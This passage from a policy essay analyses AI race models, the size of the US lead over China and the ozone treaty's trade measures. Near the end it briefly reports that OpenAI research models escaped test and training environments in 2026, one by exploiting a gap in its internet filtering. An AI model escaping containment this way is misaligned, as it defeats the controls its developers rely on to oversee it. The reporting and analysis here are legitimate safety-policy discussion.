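In the version with public information, the second team is a threat but never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about races between states, lets the trailing state act.

Two states each have one of three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology. Each turn, they may learn more, and each can deploy the technology or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1, and losing the race lowers a state's utility by e, which again stands for enmity and is always below 1.

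It is easiest to see why a laggard might gamble if its rival is about to win for certain. Waiting then costs the laggard e. Suppose that deploying now would end the race with probability p, and that this includes a probability d of causing a disaster. If the attempt fails harmlessly, the laggard loses anyway. Its expected loss from gambling is d + (1 − p) × e, which is smaller than e if

p × e > d

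Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of ending the race and an 11% chance of disaster. A laggard with an enmity of 0.6 takes the gamble, because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which is more than 0.11, but one with an enmity of 0.2 waits, because 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which is less than 0.11.

In the full model, the laggard may also catch up if it waits, but Stafford and colleagues find that the same product, p × e, largely determines which kind of race is more dangerous. If p × e is high, a race with a gap is riskier than a tie, because the laggard gambles with technology it barely understands and would be more careful if it caught up. If it is moderate, a tie is riskier, because the laggard doesn't deploy anything until it has caught up. If it is low enough, both states wait until deployment is safe. These results also require the model's other inputs to fall within certain ranges.

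When enmity is high, a leader that slows down may make the race more dangerous at first and safer later. A laggard that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts every corner on safety, so it waits. As the gap narrows, taking risks becomes worthwhile for the laggard, and the leader may respond by taking more risks too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. Once the two are level, each can compete using a version of its AI that it understands better. The worst slowdown would be one that gave the laggard a real chance of winning but ended before the two were level.

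The draft also implies that sharing safety methods with outsiders can raise the total risk, because a small safety improvement can make a dangerous technology just safe enough to deploy. In one example with low enmity, both states avoid using their most powerful versions if these carry more than about a 20% chance of disaster, but use them at every stage of the race if the chance is below about 17%. Large improvements still reduce the risk, and so do small ones if the states would have deployed the technology anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high.

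Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a bargain in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it, but if the rewards for being ahead are high, whether it does depends on the size of the gap between leader and laggard.

### When the front-runner pauses and the laggard races

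In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in a country's own interest to stop racing towards superintelligence. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that pauses takes the greatest possible care and can still reach superintelligence first, so "pausing" is closer to slow, safe development than to a complete halt. If a country that races gets there first, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which would harm both countries.

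Four quantities determine what the countries do:

- Δ is the front-runner's advantage in capability.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less an advantage matters.
- W is the winner's advantage. At 1, the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control, compared with a value of 1 for winning safely.

If both countries make the same choice, the front-runner finishes first with probability

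P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

A country that races against one that pauses multiplies its odds of finishing first by exp(0.15/σ).

The appendix gives formulas but no numerical example. Suppose Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 2, so that losing control is twice as bad as winning safely is good. The front-runner then finishes first 88% of the time if both countries make the same choice, and racing alone multiplies a country's odds of finishing first by about 4.5.

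| Front-runner | Laggard | Front-runner finishes first | Catastrophe | Front-runner's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 88% | 0% | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Pauses | Races | 62% | 5.7% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Races | Pauses | 97% | 14.6% | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Races | Races | 88% | 15% | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The laggard does better by racing, whatever the front-runner does. Since the laggard will race, the front-runner does better by pausing, with a payoff of 0.51 instead of 0.45. In the stable outcome, therefore, the front-runner holds back and its rival takes advantage, as opponents of a unilateral slowdown warn. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion.

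Even so, the chance of catastrophe is much lower than if both had raced. But the front-runner's chance of finishing first falls from 88% to 62%. Someone who mainly fears that the other country will dominate the world could reasonably think this a bad trade.

The other three situations appear when the inputs change. At the same gap, both countries race if C is below about 1.35, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption, and both pause if C is above about 3.56, which they call Safe Harmony. If the two countries were level and C were 2, the situation would be Trust, in which each country does what it expects the other to do.

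The front-runner's pause never makes the laggard keener to race. If the front-runner races, the laggard pauses only when C is above about 16.4, but if the front-runner pauses, the threshold falls to 3.56. The same pattern holds at every setting that Roussel and colleagues plot. By pausing, the laggard makes its rival more likely to win, but it has less reason to prevent that win if the front-runner has also paused, because the win would then be safe rather than dangerous. The opposite happens in Hoel's model, where one country's restraint gives the other a reason to do less.

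There is no leakage in the worked example, because the laggard would have raced anyway. The 5.7% risk comes from a coverage gap.

This assumes that the laggard's racing is no more dangerous than the front-runner's would have been. If the laggard were more dangerous but no faster, the front-runner's pause would raise the overall risk of catastrophe only if the laggard's AI had more than about a 51% chance of escaping control, 3.4 times the front-runner's 15%. This threshold is so high because the pause makes the laggard only 26 percentage points more likely to finish first.

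In the model, each country also chooses only once, and the race ends when one succeeds. Gan's figures, given earlier, show how much less a pause achieves if the second country keeps going and remains dangerous.

### A follower that catches up without adding danger

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two profit-seeking firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1. Each can slow down, stop or speed up again at any time, and responds when the other changes speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, regardless of what the firms do, and g is slower than their top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. If it goes further, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

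A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means keeping to speed g along the edge of what is safe. Let h be the constant hazard that would make racing from that edge exactly as valuable as it is with the actual, changing hazard. There are three cases:

- If h is below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is stable, and two firms that start level at the edge of safety can't keep pacing.
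- If h is between that and (1 − g) × α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If h is above (1 − g) × α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't.

The term 1 − g is how much faster firms go when they race than when they pace. If both race, each gains from its own progress (α) and loses from its rival's (β), so their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, both firms would rather race. If a firm's rival will race regardless, racing too adds (1 − g) × α to the growth of the firm's profits. If the hazard is higher than that, the firm does better to hold back alone for a while.

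With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so the same two firms could either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Suppose the leader is at the edge of safety and the follower is slightly behind. The leader slows to half speed, while the follower continues at full speed and soon catches up. If both then pace, no danger arises. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The leader wouldn't slow down if it expected this loss, even though it is only about 1.5%.

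The follower races in both versions. It adds no danger by catching up, because the danger depends on the more advanced firm. The follower earns more by catching up, and a leader is more willing to wait for a follower that will arrive soon. So if the leader slows down early on while the follower goes as fast as it can, that doesn't mean the slowdown has backfired. What the follower does once it draws level matters more.

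A rival's self-interest also gives some protection to a firm that pauses alone. Once the rival pulls ahead, its progress is what could cause a disaster, which would end its own profits too, so it has a reason to let safety knowledge catch up.

The mathematical argument works backwards from a late stage, when a firm can always secure at least what it would get from racing. One stage earlier, it can secure more by pausing, because its rival can then wait for safety and has a reason to do so. That better guarantee strengthens the same argument at the stage before, and so on. This establishes a minimum payoff for each firm and an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date, both of which hold in every stable outcome. The argument requires that the firms start level at the edge of safety, that safety knowledge advances at more than half their top speed, and that they discount future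 profits heavily enough.

In this model, firms are also more willing to slow down early, because once safety knowledge is far behind the frontier, waiting for it to catch up takes so long that the leader prefers to race forever. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but a race is still possible even when safety progresses at close to top speed.

All of this depends on safety knowledge improving at the same speed whatever the firms do. If safety research needed access to ever more capable models, slowing down would delay that research too, and waiting would achieve less.

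Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose firms can see a rival's progress only when it deploys a model. If safety advances at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains an extra lead of (1 − g) times the delay between building and deployment before anyone can react. With g at one half and a six-month delay, the firm gains three months of full-speed progress. Pacing can last despite any delay if the hazard is high, only with a short enough delay if it is intermediate, and not at all if it is low. Outside evaluators working inside companies, which Amodei has proposed, could shorten the delay.

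Armstrong and colleagues found instead that visibility can make a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to what others do, so seeing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to reduce safety. If firms can respond, visibility also deters cheating, because each knows that the other will start racing as soon as it notices a breach. Rivals have many chances to respond during a slowdown that lasts for months or years, so a model that allows responses seems closer to the situation of AI companies.

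### If a rival is certain to go ahead

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleakest conclusion. Two states are close to deploying AI that surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. The first to deploy it pays a cost, I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a prize, V, of which the other state gets a share, S. With probability 1 − π, there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

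Deploying first = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Coming second = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first becomes the better option once the prize exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S) × π]

which doesn't depend on D at all.

Suppose the winner takes everything, the AI is 80% likely to be safe, deployment costs 10, the prize is 30 and a catastrophe costs each state 100. Deploying first is worth −6 and coming second is worth −20, so each state rushes to deploy, even though both would be better off if neither did. If a catastrophe cost 1,000 instead, the payoffs would be −186 and −200, and deploying first would still be better by the same margin, 14.

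Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 with the first set of numbers and extends to 262.5 with the larger catastrophe, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which the states act against their own interests. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that convinced everyone of the danger, wouldn't stop the race, and that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work.

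But the cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one state waits, its rival will still deploy, just as soon and just as unsafely. This assumption is built into the payoff for coming second, which includes the full risk of catastrophe. Suppose instead that when one state waits, its rival deploys with some probability, and that if neither deploys, both get zero. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a state should then wait whenever that probability is below 30%. If the loss is 1,000, it should wait whenever the probability is below 93%. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal, unless the rival is almost certain to deploy.

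Roussel and colleagues find that a worse catastrophe makes pausing more attractive because, in their model, a country that pauses lowers the chance of catastrophe. In Tan's model, a state that waits changes only who gets the prize. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. That may fairly describe the last weeks before a decisive deployment, but it is less plausible for a slowdown that begins years earlier, when each side still has time to see what the other does.

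Tan allows that a state could safely put caution first if monitoring confirmed that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time. But Tan also expects good monitoring to cause a sprint at the end, when a laggard sees that its rival is nearly ready and deploys an unsafe system to avoid losing.

A state's belief that it is more careful than its rival can make the race worse. Suppose a state thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, going first appears to reduce the expected harm by 20 units, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With the numbers above, the state would deploy its AI even if the AI were worth nothing to it. The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so people who are both very afraid of AI and very confident in their own methods have the strongest reason to race. Both sides could hold this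 belief, though at most one could be right, and the evidence about which developers are more careful is too weak to justify much confidence.

Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to go first. In the first example, if the state that came second were guaranteed 40% of the prize, neither state would deploy until doing so benefited the two states overall. With an equal split, neither would gain anything from going first.

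### Which assumptions make slowing alone harmful

| Model | Who suffers the catastrophe | Size of the winner's prize | Visibility of progress | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoel (pollution) | Everyone suffers the damage, but each country pays for its own cuts | No prize | Each country knows the other's cuts | Two |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Everyone | Varies, up to a rival's success being as bad as disaster | None, own capability only, or full | Any number |
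| Stafford and colleagues | Both states; a version with private risk gives similar results | Varies, but losing is always better than disaster | Full | Two, with an extension to more |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both countries | Varies, up to winner takes all | Both know the gap, but not who will win | Two |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Both firms | No single prize; profits depend on both firms' capabilities | Full, or delayed until deployment | Two |
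| Tan | Both states | Nearly everything | Outside the formal model | Two |

Every AI race model in the table assumes in its main case that a catastrophe would harm all competitors, so that assumption can't explain why their results on slowing down differ. If an accident harmed only the developer that caused it, a leader would have less reason to fear a reckless rival's mistakes. In Tan's model, an extra penalty for unsafe AI on whoever deploys first also removes the cancellation and makes both states more cautious.

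A large prize makes slowing down alone more harmful if a laggard is close enough to win by cutting corners. The same prize may not tempt a laggard that is too far behind to win. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, an agreement among all the leading companies should therefore lead to less corner-cutting than one company's pause, at least until the companies outside the agreement are close enough to win.

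Slowing down alone also does harm if the leader gives up its lead without making AI safer, or if the rival will go ahead whatever happens and is several times as dangerous as the leader. Hidden progress makes the problem worse when firms would otherwise pace themselves, because a rival can pretend to slow down too.

One side can gain by slowing down first, even if its rival speeds up for a while, and the conditions for this are not especially unusual. Losing the race has to be bearable, the rival has to fear a catastrophe and still have time to hold back, and safety work has to continue during the delay. Slowing first is also more likely to help if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced developer.

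None of the models includes the movement of researchers, chips or money described earlier. If a slowdown sent these to an outsider, it would shorten the lead in the model by Armstrong and colleagues and improve the laggard's odds in the model by Stafford and colleagues. If the slowdown instead left the outsider less to copy, both effects would reverse. The models also take the size of the lead as given, and the lead largely determines whether an outsider such as China is a hopeless laggard, a capable one or nearly an equal.

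## How much slowing the American lead could absorb

If American companies slowed down alone, they would lose some of the United States' lead over China. How much they could safely slow down depends on the size of that lead and how quickly they could regain what they lost. Estimates of the lead's size differ, mainly because some compare each country's best models and others compare computing power.

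### The lead in months

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, American companies made every model that topped the index. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months.

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 vary. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In November, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, while Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put it at nine months, up from an earlier three to six months. These figures come from different methods, so they are weak evidence that the gap first shrank and then grew.

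Even on a single index, the lead in months can be counted in more than one way. Companies release models at irregular intervals, and a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American one's score exactly. As *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, an analyst can compare it with the American model scoring just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth curve through all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored slightly less in March (144.0) and OpenAI's o3 slightly more in April (146.8), so DeepSeek was about eight months behind by the first comparison and seven and a half by the second. The margin of error matters more, because the top of DeepSeek's uncertainty range nearly reaches the score of a model that xAI had released less than five months earlier.

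Percentages can make the same gap look trivial. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 5% below OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out the same month. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), calls the performance gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March.

An overall score can also hide large differences in particular abilities. In July, British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattack skills, including turning a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

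### The lead in compute

The American lead in compute is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Cottier and Bye examined Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They measured its cooling equipment in satellite photographs to work out how much power its computers could draw, and used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

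Horinger's true capacity could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, so Colossus 2 might be eight times as large or more than 30 times. Comparing two sites also doesn't show a country's total capacity. Chinese companies were already renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad in 2026, 12 times Horinger's estimated capacity, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

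National estimates differ mostly because they count different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Wang, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) compare each country's total compute. Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) compares two chipmakers' production, which leaves out the American chips that Chinese companies smuggle or rent. The Institute for Progress estimates that the Hudson Institute quotes do the same.

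| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Total compute, 2025 | 6.4 times |
| Freedom Frequency | Total compute, 2026 | 7 times |
| Parrack | Total AI compute, 2026 | 9 times |
| Anthropic | Future access to compute if the US tightens its controls | 11 times |
| Somala and Bye | Nvidia's and Huawei's production | 25 times |
| Hudson Institute | US and Huawei production, 2026 | 43 to 111 times |

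China is only months behind the United States with about a ninth of the compute. One reason, as RAND points out, is that companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. China can find enough for a few strong models, but then has less for experiments, other developers and serving customers.

Copying also helps Chinese developers keep up. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months is more consistent with repeatedly distilling American models and then releasing Chinese ones than with independent research. Without distillation, it says, the American lead might be far larger than seven months. Distillation is probably part of the explanation, but a steady lag would also appear if Chinese developers mostly learned from published research.

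The gap in months compares the countries' best models today, while the gap in compute is a better guide to how fast each country could advance next and how widely it could use its AI.

### Spending a lead and winning it back

Avi Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States has room to slow down because its lead in compute, unlike its lead in research, amounts to several years. Under the pacing Parrack considers, companies would slow their research but keep deploying AI as before. Parrack assumes this would be good for safety and asks how it would affect national security.

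The United States has nine times China's compute, but a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, presumably because more companies share the American total. Extra compute also doesn't speed up research in proportion. It lets a company run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a company with 3.5 times the compute of an equally capable rival does research about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to the square root of 3.5, so doubling the speed would take about four times the compute.

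On these figures, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used twice as much research compute as the Chinese company, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would still grow.

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and stops frontier research for four months. China makes four months of progress, so the lead falls to three months. If American companies then progress 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, the lead grows by 0.9 months every month and returns to seven months after about four and a half.

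Epoch AI's figures cast doubt on this calculation. If American research were already 1.9 times as fast, and nothing offset the difference, the lead should have been growing by almost 11 months a year, but the figures show nothing like that. Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research, so the past may be a poor guide. But copying may also have cancelled most of the American advantage, and it could do so again after a pause.

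Suppose copying now makes up for the whole difference in speed between American and Chinese developers, and helps less as the gap shrinks. The four-month pause then shortens the American lead by only about three and a half months, because Chinese developers have less to copy. But the United States needs another ten months to win back half of that loss. How quickly the lead comes back therefore depends heavily on whether American companies can stop others copying their models.

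They could also withhold new models while continuing to develop them. *America First* points out that publishing new capabilities more slowly need not slow internal progress nearly as much. This would protect the lead but do little about loss of control inside the companies, because a model can escape before it is released, as the OpenAI model did in August.

Parrack also argues that the United States would run far more AI than China even if Chinese models became equally good. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, China would have half a unit left for deployment and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each matched China's research, the United States would still have 15 times as much. Parrack thinks this would allow several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. That is reassuring if the two sides'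 models are about equal, but the Kimi K3 results suggest that a few months can make a large difference to what a single attacker can do.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also relies on the compute gap, which it puts at ten times and growing.

### Three ways the plan could fail

Parrack considers three objections. China might pool its compute while American companies could not, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

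Pooling looks like a more serious threat than Parrack's summary suggests. According to the summary, each leading American company could match half of China's compute with a small fraction of its own, but this is hard to reconcile with the figure of 3.5. Suppose the leading Chinese company has 20% of China's compute. Its American counterpart, with 3.5 times as much, then has 70% as much as all of China and would need about 71% of its compute to match half of China's. In that case, a project that pooled all of China's compute would be larger than any single American company's. An American company would stay ahead of a fully pooled Chinese project only if its Chinese counterpart already had more than 29% of China's compute.

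Pooling would be difficult and disruptive for China. The chips belong to competing companies, which would have to stop using them for customers, and they are spread over many sites, some of them abroad. The United States would still have nine times China's total, so its government could respond by helping American companies pool their chips. An agreement to slow down should therefore include a plan for the United States to do this quickly.

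If export controls failed, the American speed advantage would shrink more slowly than the compute gap, because speed depends on roughly the square root of compute. If Chinese companies doubled their compute and American companies added none, the advantage would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.3. It would disappear if Chinese compute grew 3.5-fold. ServerNews reports a forecast that the compute China rents abroad will grow from one million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but the forecast was made before the United States restricted such rentals in November.

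With weak controls, the United States would eventually lose its compute advantage whether or not it slowed down. Slowing down would leave it with a smaller lead in models to fall back on, so the case for doing so depends on enforcing the controls.

An accidental loss of the lead is the hardest risk to rule out. Parrack suggests that the United States could set its research spending at, for example, twice China's, so that American companies would speed up when Chinese ones did. But this would require knowing how much compute Chinese companies were devoting to research, including chips they had smuggled or rented. Published test scores are a poor substitute because companies on both sides have models they haven't released. If the lead might be from four to nine months, a six-month halt would be reckless, while a modest slowdown would leave time to notice a mistake.

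Parrack says American companies are not on track to protect their models against a determined state, so China could steal much or all of the research lead overnight. A slowdown would give the companies time to improve security. It would also give up less than it appears to, since the United States can't count on keeping a lead that China could steal.

### The case for keeping the lead

Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028 in its May policy paper. In one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and obstructed distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Companies in both countries then feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also thinks China is most likely to cooperate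 on safety when the United States is far ahead.

If this is right, a slowdown that cut the lead from seven months to one could make American companies less careful just as they were trying to become more careful. That is a good reason not to use up the whole lead, but a weaker reason not to use any of it, because most American companies' closest competitors are other American companies. These companies would press each other to cut corners even if China were two years behind. An agreement among them would ease that pressure, though it might increase the pressure from China.

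Sarah Kreps argues for speed on different grounds in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, so a slowdown would prolong the danger. During that period, governments know that something transformative is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got, so they may assume the worst and feel pressure to act before a rival becomes stronger. Kreps compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to repeated crises. Once AGI exists, she argues, governments could use it to simulate how others would react to sanctions or a blockade, and so avoid misreading each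 other.

The argument depends as much on transparency as on speed. Kreps assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but admits that a country that reveals more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage. A slowdown with inspections could provide more of this information than a race in which both sides hide their work. Kreps also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. An extra year of uncertainty would make little difference over that period. If AGI is much closer, governments would have little time to build the shared simulations that are supposed to make AGI stabilising.

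Miles Brundage disagrees with Kreps in the same collection. He says competition had already shortened safety testing. Two years earlier, he says, companies had sometimes held models back for many months, but outside testers were now getting days or weeks. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add that rapid progress could itself raise the risk of war. AI capabilities are hard to count, so rivals may disagree about who is stronger, and either may fear that the balance is about to shift.

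### Spending the lead early or late

Some people who support an international agreement still oppose an early American pause. They think a lead will be most valuable when AI is close to surpassing people, because the leader can then stop to fix a serious problem without being overtaken. If it has already used up its lead by pausing when models were less dangerous, it may have to keep going despite the problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a related argument in 2024, in the chapter of *Situational Awareness* titled "The Free World Must Prevail". He warned that a tight race through a period of very rapid AI progress would force everyone to abandon caution, so every month of lead would matter for safety.

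A month of safety research is probably worth more later, when researchers will have the dangerous models, or similar ones, to study and more capable AI to help them. But there are two reasons not to save the whole lead until then.

The same lead may allow a shorter delay later. A lead equal to seven months of Chinese progress at today's speed lets the United States pause for seven months before China catches up. If AI made Chinese research three times as fast and the gap in capability stayed the same, China would close it in just over two months. Saving the lead for later would make sense only if a month of delay were worth at least three times as much then as now. The United States might speed up first and widen the gap, which would strengthen the case for saving the lead.

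Giving up some of the lead early also does little harm if the lead recovers in time. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period will be 2027 and 2028, while Chinese chipmakers are still catching up. A four-month pause beginning in December 2026 would end in April 2027. In the optimistic calculation above, the United States would regain its full lead by late summer. If copying continued as before, by early 2028 it would have regained only half of what it had lost.

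The lead is worth using early mainly for work that has to start early, such as securing model weights and building ways to check compliance. Research that needs more capable models can wait. A large part of the lead should remain for the last stretch, because nobody knows when that will begin.

### What if China paused?

Suppose China convincingly stopped frontier development for six months while the United States did not. This hypothetical helps separate the effects of slowing down in general from the effects of the leader slowing down.

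A Chinese pause would widen the American lead from seven months to about 13, within the range Anthropic hopes for. American companies would have less reason to fear Chinese competition, and by Anthropic's reasoning they could take more care. They might not, since they would still be competing with each other, and the US government might see a chance to pull further ahead. Still, few people would expect the pause to make American companies reckless or to increase the danger overall.

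Some of this would apply in reverse. A Chinese government that saw American companies stop might feel less threatened, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Anyone who expects the United States to press its advantage after a Chinese pause should expect China to do the same after an American one, and should at least consider that China might relax if they think the United States would.

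A pause by the follower widens the gap immediately, while a pause by the leader narrows it, and the follower gains a comfortable lead only if the leader's pause continues well after the follower has caught up. American models are also more useful to Chinese developers than Chinese models are to American developers, so an American pause would slow China more than a Chinese pause would slow the United States. The thought experiment is therefore a good argument against assuming that China would automatically race, but not against worrying about a narrower lead.

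### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI slowed down on its own twice between August and October 2026. On 18 August, after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, the company said it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios described this as a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

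By 11 September, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI was so short of compute for its customers that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it had a ready use for any chips that a pause freed.

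On 20 September, another research model escaped from a restricted training environment by exploiting a gap in its internet filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It used part of that time to draft new rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring companies to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

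Rivals kept releasing new models. Anthropic published the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and on 17 November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Fable 5.2.

OpenAI evidently stayed in the leading group despite the pauses, but we can't conclude much more from them. Together they lasted about 25 days, roughly an eighth of a seven-month lead, and stopped only part of the company's work. OpenAI may have trained much of GPT-6.2 Astra before or between them, and nobody knows where the model would have ranked without them. The pauses were also too short for a foreign government or investor to respond by building anything. They were emergency responses to accidents, whereas a planned slowdown would give rivals notice and might last for years.

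The accidents give some support to Parrack's suggestion that pacing might slow research little because it would prevent setbacks. But the two pauses totalled 25 days, only 7% of a year. If careful pacing had prevented both pauses and nothing else, it would have saved time overall only if it slowed OpenAI by less than 7%. Parrack also counts failed training runs and a cancelled release, and estimates that such setbacks waste weeks to months in total. Even preventing the loss of three months in a year would offset only a 25% reduction in speed, so running research at half speed would still use up a good part of the lead.

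## Trade restrictions on outsiders, from the ozone treaty to AI chips

The parties to an agreement can reduce leakage by restricting trade with outsiders. For example, if outsiders need foreign chips to speed up their AI development, the parties can refuse to sell them any. The best-known treaty with such restrictions is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Most countries were outside it at first, but almost all had joined ten years later.

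### How the ozone treaty treated outsiders

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and to clean electronics. They damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. A tonne did the same damage whether it was released by a country inside or outside the Montreal Protocol, so break-even leakage was 100%. The Protocol originally required its parties to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. The parties later agreed to phase them out completely, by the end of 1995 for developed countries.

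OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the restrictions on trade with non-parties grew in stages:

- Imports of the main CFCs from non-parties became illegal in 1990, and exports to them in 1993.
- In 1992 a list of products containing CFCs took effect, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. Parties had a year to ban imports of these from non-parties.
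- The parties also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics. Experts advised in 1993 that detecting the traces would cost far more than it was worth, and the parties dropped the idea.

A state could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions without joining. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, parties may trade normally with a non-party if they determine from its data that it fully complies with the treaty's limits.

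The countries that made most of the world's CFCs negotiated the treaty. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990. Developing countries used few CFCs and were reluctant to accept limits to fix a problem they had not caused. But India and China had almost 40% of the world's people, and if all those people bought refrigerators that used CFCs, the cuts elsewhere would hardly matter.

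The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. It also let developed countries exceed their own production limits by up to 15% to supply developing countries, so that those countries would not need to build factories. India and China still refused to join without adequate financial help. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of complying. They set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then grew quickly. By 1997 the treaty had 163 parties, and only 24 states, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside.

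South Korea was a harder case, because it could probably have managed without foreign CFCs. Its factories met 36% of its demand for them in 1989 and 52% in 1990. It also expected adapting to cost much more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the Protocol threatened its access to American and European markets. The threat worked, and South Korea joined in 1992, a year before the parties gave up on banning products made with CFCs because a ban was impractical.

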